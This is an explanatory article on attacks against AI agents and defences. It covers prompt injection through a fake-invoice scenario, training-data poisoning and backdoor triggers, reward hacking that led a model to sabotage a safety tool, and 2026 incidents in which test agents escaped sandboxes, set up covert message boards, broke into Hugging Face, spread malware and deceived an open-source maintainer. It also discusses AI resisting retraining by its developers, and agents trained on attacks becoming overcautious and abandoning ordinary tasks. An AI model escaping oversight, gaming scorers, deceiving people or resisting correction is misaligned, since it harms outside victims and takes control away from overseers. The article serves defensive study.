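Games between humans and KataGo show how much difference an exploit can make. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But he started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains. The expert who used the ring attack had given an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone advantage and still won.

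In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be bad players. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick. His remarks suggest that strong players still take the weakness seriously, but they aren't a test of the newest programs.

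### What Go can and can't tell us about other AI

In some ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than an AI office assistant. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, the rules never change, and the program has trained against an opponent from the beginning. An office assistant must handle almost any text a stranger might write. If developers struggle to remove a known weakness from a superhuman Go program, they can't assume that a general-purpose AI will become secure just by becoming more capable.

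However, KataGo can't read a warning about ring attacks or consider why its opponent is playing strangely. A capable language model can do both, at least to some extent, and can sometimes explain why a text looks like an attack. The researchers also had plenty of opportunity to practise, which not every real attacker would have. The Go results are therefore better evidence that skill doesn't guarantee resistance than of how often attacks on future language models would succeed.

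These examples also concern a program's mistakes rather than its goals. The ring attack led KataGo to make bad moves while it was still playing to win, much as a forged email can lead an assistant to do the wrong thing while trying to help its user.

### Fewer successful attacks can do more harm

An AI that is harder to corrupt can still do more damage if an attacker succeeds. People give a more capable agent more access because it is more useful and usually more reliable. Its skill also makes it more likely to finish a harmful task. An older assistant might obey an order to copy a company's customer records but fail to find them, while a newer one that obeyed would find them and work out how to send them.

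A rough formula for the expected harm from attacks is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of obeying × chance of finishing the task × damage per finished task

The following example uses invented numbers for a company whose AI faces 1,000 attacks a year. The older assistant can only handle email. The newer agent can also make payments and manage the company's servers.

| | Older assistant | Newer agent | Newer agent with tight limits |
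|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of obeying | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of finishing the task | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful tasks finished | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Damage from each | $500 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10,000 | $200,000 | $4,000 |

The newer agent is ten times as good at resisting attacks, and the number of harmful tasks it finishes falls from 20 to 4. But each finished task does 100 times as much damage, so the expected harm is 20 times as high. With a fifth as many finished tasks, the company is worse off whenever the average damage per task grows more than fivefold.

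The last column shows that greater ability doesn't have to lead to more harm. The agent is just as skilled as before, but the company has limited what the agent can spend and change. Those limits would also make the agent less useful, so companies may be reluctant to set them.

The newer agent may also attract more attacks, because criminals have more reason to attack an agent that controls a bank account than one that summarises newsletters. If it attracted 5,000 attacks a year instead of 1,000, its expected harm without limits would rise to $1 million, even though the same share of attacks succeeded.

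### An AI that also resists its developers

The goal-preservation argument also implies that an AI that protects its goals from attackers may protect them from its own developers. Retraining by a developer and poisoning by a criminal both change the AI's weights, and both could leave it with different goals. The chess robot has the same reason to resist either, even if its owner has a good reason for wanting it to play checkers.

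An AI's ability to prevent changes to its goals would be a serious problem if the original goals were wrong, whether because of poisoned data or an ordinary mistake in training. Developers currently deal with such mistakes by changing the model, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT became too flattering. If a model could prevent those changes, the mistakes could become permanent.

Developers might try to build an AI that resists strangers but accepts correction from them. Bostrom's exceptions leave room for this, since an agent can have goals about what its own goals should be. An AI that wanted to have whatever goals its developers approved of would have a reason to cooperate with retraining. But it would need a reliable way to tell who its developers were. An attacker who impersonated them, or stole the credentials they use to authorise changes, could get the AI to cooperate with harmful changes.

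Self-Aware Systems describes another way an AI might accept correction. A system threatened with destruction might agree to a change that preserved some of its original goals, as a criminal might agree to rehabilitation. The agreement would last only while the developers could still destroy the system, and a more capable AI might be better at stopping them.

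## What protects an AI from harmful content, and how well?

Today's defences stop most harmful content, but none stops all of it. Developers can filter a model's training data, train the model to resist planted instructions, screen what it reads, and limit what it can do. Limits on actions are usually the most dependable, because they can still work after an attack has fooled the model. They also make an agent less useful, so companies have to decide how much risk to accept.

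Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay an emailed invoice that appears to come from a paper supplier. The agent can read the company's email and make payments from its bank account. The email is from a criminal, who has copied the supplier's usual invoice for $4,800 but changed the account number. The email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's customer list to an outside address. The two tricks call for different defences because the hidden text is an instruction, while the account number is false information in a place where the agent has to look for true information.

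### Keeping poison out of the training data

If someone had planted a backdoor that made the model approve any invoice containing a certain phrase, the bookkeeper could do little about it. The developer has the best chance of preventing this by acting before training starts.

Developers can record where each training document comes from. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. If a source turns out to be malicious, developers can use the records to remove everything that came from it, although a model already trained on that text would need retraining.

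Graf and colleagues propose treating users' comments separately from the rest of a page. Most filters judge a whole page at once, so a bad comment can get through if it appears under a good article. Developers could apply a stricter filter to comments or remove them all, though that would also remove some useful discussion. They could also compare copies of a page from different dates and be more suspicious of recently added comments.

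Website owners can help by requiring an account to comment and limiting how fast anyone can post. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on about 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect much of the web. They did not test how much poison any of these measures would stop.

### Why a filter must miss almost nothing

If *N* poisoned documents would reach the training data without a filter, and the filter catches a share *r* of them, then *N*(1 − *r*) get through. If 250 are enough for an attack, as in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, the filter has to catch a share greater than 1 − 250/*N* to let fewer than 250 through.

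| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Share it must catch to let through fewer than 250 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 75% |
| 10,000 | over 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.75% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.975% |

An attacker can therefore respond to a better filter by planting more documents, although a million copies of the same odd claim would be easier to notice than a thousand. Poisoned documents are also hard to filter out when they are ordinary technical prose, as the most effective ones were in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

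An imperfect filter is more useful against a backdoor that needs many poisoned documents. In one training run, 500,000 poisoned documents with the inserted trigger made the largest model write the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 20.0% of requests. With 50,000 documents, it did so for 0.8%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a filter catching 90% of the poisoned documents could have made that backdoor nearly useless.

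### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers also filter training data to stop a model from learning how to do harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the main collection. They could remove all the flagged documents or pass them to a small classifier, which returned the harmless ones to the collection. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

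They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology than a model trained on unfiltered data, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The effect of the filtering was also hard to reverse. Someone who downloads an open model can usually undo its safety training with a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still had little of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

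But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in their context. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of question. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

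This kind of filter can probably miss more documents than a filter for poisoned data and still work, because a few stray papers on a subject don't make a model an expert. It also solves a different problem, since a model with no knowledge of viruses could still have a backdoor or forward a customer list. Developers can also add text to the training data instead of removing it, such as the stories about well-behaved AI described earlier.

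### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A developer who suspects poisoning can test the finished model, but guessing the trigger may be hopeless. A four-word trigger from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10¹⁶ phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

A trigger that covers many situations is more useful to an attacker but also easier for testers to find. The natural trigger that Hu and colleagues planted, Anthropic's name in a file path, worked just as well with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. A developer who tested the agent with many companies' names in file paths would probably have noticed something wrong, because the largest model wrote the harmful command about half the time.

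Developers can also search a model's internal activity for signs of a hidden behaviour. This may narrow the search, but they can't tell from an unfamiliar pattern what the model will do, and they can't rule out a hidden behaviour just because they found no signs of one.

### Training models to rank instructions

Once the agent opens the criminal's email, protection depends partly on the model's training. Developers train models to put the developer's instructions first and the user's second, and to treat text from web pages and emails as information rather than instructions. A well-trained model would probably ignore the order to forward the customer list, because the bookkeeper only asked it to pay an invoice. But it might still use the false account number, because reading the invoice's details is part of the task.

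An easier method leaves the model unchanged and either marks the outside text or repeats the user's request after it. These measures work against simple attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but over 95% succeeded when the attacker could adapt.

Developers therefore also train models on attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to users.

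Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model may learn to resist the attacks it has seen without learning to resist others. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that training on a larger collection of attacks could leave an agent easier to hijack than training on a smaller one.

The researchers used two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack two small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained copies of each model on each collection, using either examples of good behaviour or rewards. They then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked by the most successful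 kind of attack. The last column is for a third attack program, which the researchers built themselves.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the differences is large. The others are one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers picked them because simple attacks had already worked on them. The comparison is between agents trained on different collections, so it doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

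He and colleagues think that PISmith mostly reworded the same few tricks. Their own program earns an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new trick. It collected the most attacks and produced the strongest agents, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Variety seems to matter more than number, although the collections also differed in other ways.

Training on attacks can also make an agent too cautious, so that it abandons an ordinary task, such as paying an invoice, whenever an email looks odd. Llama 8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to about 16% after training on either of the existing collections of examples of good behaviour. The researchers' full method avoided this by rewarding the model for finishing the user's task and for checking that each action served that task.

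### Screening what the model reads

A separate classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise planted instructions, can inspect an email before the main model receives it. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, a classifier called PromptGuard stopped every attack of two common kinds, but 31% of attacks of another kind succeeded.

PromptGuard also discards the whole text when it finds something suspicious. Under attack, agents using it finished the user's task 26% of the time on average, compared with 44% for agents with no defence. In the invoice example, it might protect the customer list by discarding the email, but the bookkeeper would have to find out why nothing had happened.

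False alarms are a bigger problem here than in training data, where developers can discard millions of harmless pages without much consequence. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions at about one web address in 124,000. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless page in 1,000, it would raise about 124 false alarms for every page with a real instruction, and most of those instructions are not dangerous. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

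### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to design the agent so that outside text can't determine its actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between a planning model, which receives the user's request but not the outside text, and a reading model, which receives the outside text but has no tools.

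In the invoice example, the planning model would write a short program to find the supplier's latest invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Ordinary software would run the program and use the reading model to extract the two numbers. The hidden instruction would reach only the reading model, which can't send anything, and the program would have no step for forwarding a customer list.

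The false account number can still get through, because the program is supposed to extract it. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Before using a tool, the software checks these labels against a set of rules. A rule that payments may only go to accounts on the company's own list of suppliers would block the criminal's account. But if nobody thinks of that rule, CaMeL could protect the customer list and still pay the criminal $4,800.

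He and colleagues tested CaMeL with fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 57.7%. Their own trained model did better on both measures, with an attack success rate of 0.5% and 64.9% of tasks completed. They did not test CaMeL against attackers who adapt. CaMeL should have an advantage against such attackers, because a cleverly worded email can't add a step to the program.

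Simplified versions may not offer the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style check on an agent's commands didn't clearly reduce successful attacks. Progent, a permission system, didn't clearly help either, and it reduced the useful work done by three of four models by 64% to 75%. Both were the researchers' own adaptations, so the results are weak evidence against the full designs.

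CaMeL also can't handle tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text, because it needs to plan the steps in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that designs of this kind have no solution for such tasks. For example, a bookkeeper might ask an agent to "do whatever the supplier's email says", but CaMeL prevents the agent from taking instructions from the email.

The protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a group of agents that had to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. One agent included the planted text in its message to another, which treated the message as a request from its user and sent the email.

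A new version of CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and outside text separate when agents communicate. In a wider test, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks can therefore succeed when agents use CaMeL separately, but this seems to be uncommon. Multi-CaMeL made agents less useful, though only modestly for the most capable models.

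### Limiting what an agent can do

The last chance to stop an attack is just before the agent acts. Defences at this point also work against poisoned models because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a backdoor does no damage until the agent carries out a particular command, whatever the trigger was.

The simplest measure is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. David C recommends a stricter version, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While an AI is processing someone's text, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. A stranger can't make payments from a company's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. It could prepare the payment and leave it for the bookkeeper.

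Limiting which tools an agent can use is often not enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to send email. A planted instruction could make it send out private data, so the company would also need to limit who the agent can write to and what it can attach.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the company's other files and computers. It can contain malware, but it can't prevent a harmful payment that the agent is allowed to make. Sandboxes can also have flaws, and some test environments have failed to contain their agents.

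OpenAI's agents ask the user to confirm risky steps, but this will stop the criminal only if the confirmation request shows the account number and the bookkeeper checks it against a trusted record. Someone who approves fifty payments a day may stop checking. OpenAI also advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it specific tasks, since telling it to "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for planted text to influence the agent.

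Ordinary software can check an action more consistently than a tired person. For example, it can block payments above a certain amount or commands that aren't on an approved list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine sets of defences using more than 20,000 attacks meant to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that leaked nothing, across 15,000 attacks, was a program that checked the model's answers before users received them. But recognising a known secret in an answer is easier than judging whether a payment is legitimate.

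Logs can help a company notice an attack before it succeeds. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their methods, so a series of failed tool requests in the logs may be an early warning.

### What several layers stop together

Suppose criminals send 10,000 fake invoices to companies that use the same four defences. A classifier screens each email, the model may resist it, software checks the payment, and a person must approve it. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the second column shows how often each defence would fail if it faced all 10,000 emails alone, and the others show how many attacks remain after each step.

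| Defence | Failure rate on its own | Attacks left if failures are independent | Attacks left if 100 are expert forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 20% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Model | 5% | 100 | 153 |
| Payment check | 10% | 10 | 65 |
| Person | 30% | 3 | 48 |

If the four defences fail independently, we can multiply their failure rates to find how many of 10,000 attacks get through, which is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3. Together the defences would stop 99.97% of the attacks, although each one alone would miss between 5% and 30%.

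The last column shows what happens if 100 of the emails are expert forgeries, which get past the classifier 90% of the time and past each of the other defences 80% of the time. The remaining emails are slightly easier to stop than before, so each defence's overall failure rate is unchanged. But 48 attacks now succeed instead of 3, 46 of them expert forgeries, and testing each defence separately would not reveal the increase.

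Real failures are often related in this way. A classifier and an agent may both be language models trained on similar attacks, so the same unfamiliar wording can fool both. The person may rely on a summary from an agent that the email has already misled. A criminal who can test attacks against the whole system will keep only those that get past every defence.

Defences should therefore rely on different information. Suppose the payment check compares the account number with a supplier list that nobody can change by email. It might still fail 10% of the time, for example because the list is out of date, but no more often for an expert forgery than for a crude one. Successful attacks in the example would then fall from 48 to about 8, even though the check's overall failure rate is the same.

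### Can prompt injection be solved?

In December 2025, David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that similar attacks on databases are. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams.

Models have become much harder to hijack since then, but automated attackers have also improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected from human competitors now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. For the study, groups of AI agents searched 100 simulated tasks for new attacks that would make a model take a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor.

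Attacking agents that ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Google's strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, in up to 150 attempts per task. Agents that ran on Argon itself succeeded against it in 13% of the tasks within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. Attacks succeeded in 99% of the tasks against each of three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash).

These results probably overstate the danger to Google's customers, because the researchers turned off the protections outside the model. A model might also refuse a harmful action more often than a harmless one. But the results show that a model can resist every attack from one attacker and still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved" and that developers shouldn't rely only on training the model.

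Designs like CaMeL can guarantee that an email won't add new steps to an agent's plan, but not that the information in the email is true. They also don't suit tasks that an agent has to work out as it goes along. David C advises that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a language model for that job. The bookkeeper could still have the agent read the invoices and fill in the payment forms, as long as someone else checks the account numbers and releases the money.

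## How does this compare with the danger from an AI's own goals?

An AI can become dangerous without picking up anything malicious, because ordinary training can leave it with aims its developers never intended. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several real organisations while trying to pass security tests, apparently without anyone having planted malware or instructions to make them do it. Researchers disagree about whether those agents had goals of their own or just pursued their assigned task too persistently.

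### How training can produce the wrong goal

A goal, in this sense, is an outcome that a system keeps working towards when circumstances change. It doesn't require feelings or secret wishes.

Developers can't write such a goal into a language model directly. During post-training, they reward outputs that score well on some measure, which rarely matches exactly what they want. If they reward code for passing a set of tests, a trick that makes the tests pass gets the same reward as a working program. A model that happens to find the trick will then use it more often. Researchers call this reward hacking.

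OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent in training had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI says that all current leading language models do some reward hacking, and that it is hard to distinguish from the clever shortcuts users often want.

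A wrong goal is more dangerous if it gives an agent a reason to gain power. Omohundro and Bostrom, who argued that an AI would protect its goals from change, also argued that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, known as instrumental goals. An agent could run a factory, cure a disease or win at chess more reliably with extra money and computers, and it couldn't do any of these if someone turned it off.

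A simple inequality shows why the content of the goal hardly matters. Suppose an agent would succeed with probability *p* using only the access it has, and with probability *q* if it also took access it shouldn't have. Let *V* be the weight it gives to success, and *c* the weight it gives to everything against overstepping, such as the risk that someone stops it or a trained reluctance to break rules. Overstepping comes out ahead if

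(*q* − *p*)*V* > *c*

This holds for any goal that extra access would help achieve. It also suggests that trouble is more likely when the agent would otherwise probably fail. An agent that already succeeds 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point by overstepping, but if its task is impossible without overstepping, then *p* = 0 and the gain is *q*.

The argument doesn't imply that every AI will try to seize power. An agent with a small task and an hour to finish it has little use for a data centre, and good training may make *c* large enough to outweigh any gain. Language models also may not weigh their options this way.

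### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could cheat on, for example by making a test program quit early and report success. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with criminals and sabotage safety research. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool 12% of the time.

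Before the coding tasks, the researchers taught the model about these tricks, either by training it on documents that described them or by explaining them in its instructions. This knowledge alone did not make the model malicious. Its misconduct rose sharply when it began to use the tricks during training and earn rewards for them. The rewards turned the tricks into a habit, which had much wider effects.

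An attacker could in principle contribute to this process by publishing descriptions of such tricks, but would gain little, because programmers already discuss them online and capable models find new ones themselves, as OpenAI's did.

Whether the model has permission to cheat also seems to matter. When the researchers told it that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. Emergent misalignment from insecure code likewise disappeared when the user had asked for the flaws. Ordinary safety training worked less well. It made the model behave in conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

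### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an isolated environment with no approved way to reach the internet or the other agents. All of them could use an internal service that supplied software packages. Some found a way to leave messages for each other on that service, and later to reach the internet through it.

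Once online, the agents found passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 parts of its data-processing service and download four private collections of code. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

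OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

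The inequality predicts trouble when tasks are impossible, and many of these were. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

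| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computers, passwords or keys | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help the other agents | 21 |

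The third row is close to what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, since computers and passwords are useful for almost any task. The exact numbers are less certain, because the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack.

The agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret codes. They kept going because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have gotten full marks without attacking anyone.

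Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One justified taking part by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to a dataset. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

OpenAI had some warning. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the package service as a message board, but the staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. That makes it hard to believe that the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt, as some commentators suspect, according to Pinsent Masons.

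### Two more sets of incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the break-ins mentioned earlier, in which its models entered the systems of three real organisations over six test runs. The models' task was to break into fictional companies. They were wrongly told they had no internet access because of the misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside evaluator.

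The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the worst case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the stolen passwords to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

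The third, an unreleased model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the test.

A similar case soon emerged at OpenAI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that one of the company's models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company, also during a test with Irregular.

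The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access to find out what they could do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of two security challenges in late July. Agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of those runs: nine of Mythos 5's 43 and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, but most were part of a single long effort by one agent.

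That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Willison (2026) says it apparently connected the project with its challenge by mistake. The agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had one of the invented people back up the denial. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

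### Did anything on the internet set them off?

None of the three organisations lists content planted by an outsider as a cause. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Anthropic blames the misunderstanding over internet access, and AISI blames persistence, difficult and sometimes misconfigured tasks, and loose controls. Poisoned training data is harder to rule out, but the agents' behaviour can be explained without it. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind its research model, it found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems increased as training went on.

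The internet provided much of what the agents used, including exposed passwords and published information about security flaws. It also misled OpenAI's agents, who expected a strict scorer because they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym. Nobody wrote the paper to manipulate an AI, but it seems to have been an important reason why the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

The nearest thing to harmful planted text was the messages the agents wrote for each other. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack and found that over 90% joined it. An agent that might have given up on an impossible task instead found tools, stolen passwords and requests for help on the board. As with indirect prompt injection, text that an agent came across while working changed what it did, but these agents were already looking for a way to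 cheat when they found one in the messages.

### Own goals or too much determination?

Anthropic says it saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational mistake than a failure of alignment. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Axios that the summer's incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". But Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that the models did things their developers had trained them not to do, so better testing alone won't solve the problem.

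Anthropic's description fits its own incidents fairly well. Its models were told to break into something and falsely told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they assumed anything they could reach was part of the exercise. The description fits Opus 4.7 least, because that model continued after recognising a real company.

It doesn't fit the break-in at Hugging Face. The task was to exploit one particular flaw, and according to the instructions, other methods would fail. The agents tried to get a passing mark using methods the instructions ruled out. That is an unintended goal, though a narrow one that training on rewards would naturally produce.

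Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run or ruin their own task, because the results would help other agents cheat. One wrote that it should "obey collective". Too much determination to finish an assigned task can't explain this behavior. The agents may have been applying a habit from training, where OpenAI had rewarded some of its models for working with other agents.

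These experiments are also evidence against one part of the theory of instrumental goals. The agents sought access and resources, as the theory predicts, but many put little weight on staying in operation. An agent that expects to stop when its task ends may have no reason to care about surviving.

Deception is the most worrying part of the UK tests, but it is unclear whether the agent thought its victims were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 thought GitHub was probably real and the year was probably 2026, but apparently decided that the developers were part of the test. In Anthropic's incident, the same model had taken the 2026 date as a sign that everything was fake. A model whose judgments about what is real are this inconsistent could do serious harm without intending to hurt anybody.

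All of these incidents happened in security tests with reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its research agents were over 100 times less likely to attack off-limits systems when they had the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. But Transformer points out that some customers and employees can use the models without the usual restrictions on hacking, and that freely available models may soon be equally capable.

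It seems fair to call most of this behaviour misalignment, since the developers didn't intend or want it. But it isn't evidence that the models have a hidden long-term plan, because everything they did was related to a test.

### The two risks side by side

| | Corruption from the internet | Misalignment from training |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Malware, planted instructions or poisoned training data | Rewards and examples that teach something unintended |
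| Needs an attacker? | Usually | No |
| Copies that fail together | Those that meet the planted text, or every copy if the weights are poisoned | Potentially every copy, in situations that bring the behaviour out |
| Warning signs | Strange text or network traffic in the logs; often none for a backdoor | Cheating in training, especially on hard tasks; written reasoning about breaking rules |
| Remedy | Delete the text, clean the computer and limit permissions; retrain if the weights are poisoned | Correct the rewards and retrain; limit permissions and monitor the agents in the meantime |
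| Worst plausible outcome | A criminal or government controls a widely used AI | Nobody can regain control of a very capable AI |

The last row is about future systems. No agent in the 2026 incidents came close to either outcome. Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out of its systems, and AISI shut its agents down within an hour of a security alert. But Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it later reviewed its records.

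Someone who hijacks an agent usually wants money or secrets, and can choose the most valuable target and the best moment to attack. A misaligned agent may do something that benefits nobody, such as attacking a company to get a high score from a scorer that doesn't exist. But with a misaligned agent there is no criminal to arrest or hostile web page to take down, and the behaviour can return whenever another copy of the agent gets a similar task.

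Large numbers of agents also make rare behaviour likely. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that only one agent in 10,000 would think of starting an unauthorised message board. If a company runs 30,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Other agents then only have to find the board and join, which takes much less initiative. At OpenAI, one agent set up the main board, and more than 50 were using it within a few hours. Testing agents one at a time would probably miss this danger.

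### Where the two risks meet

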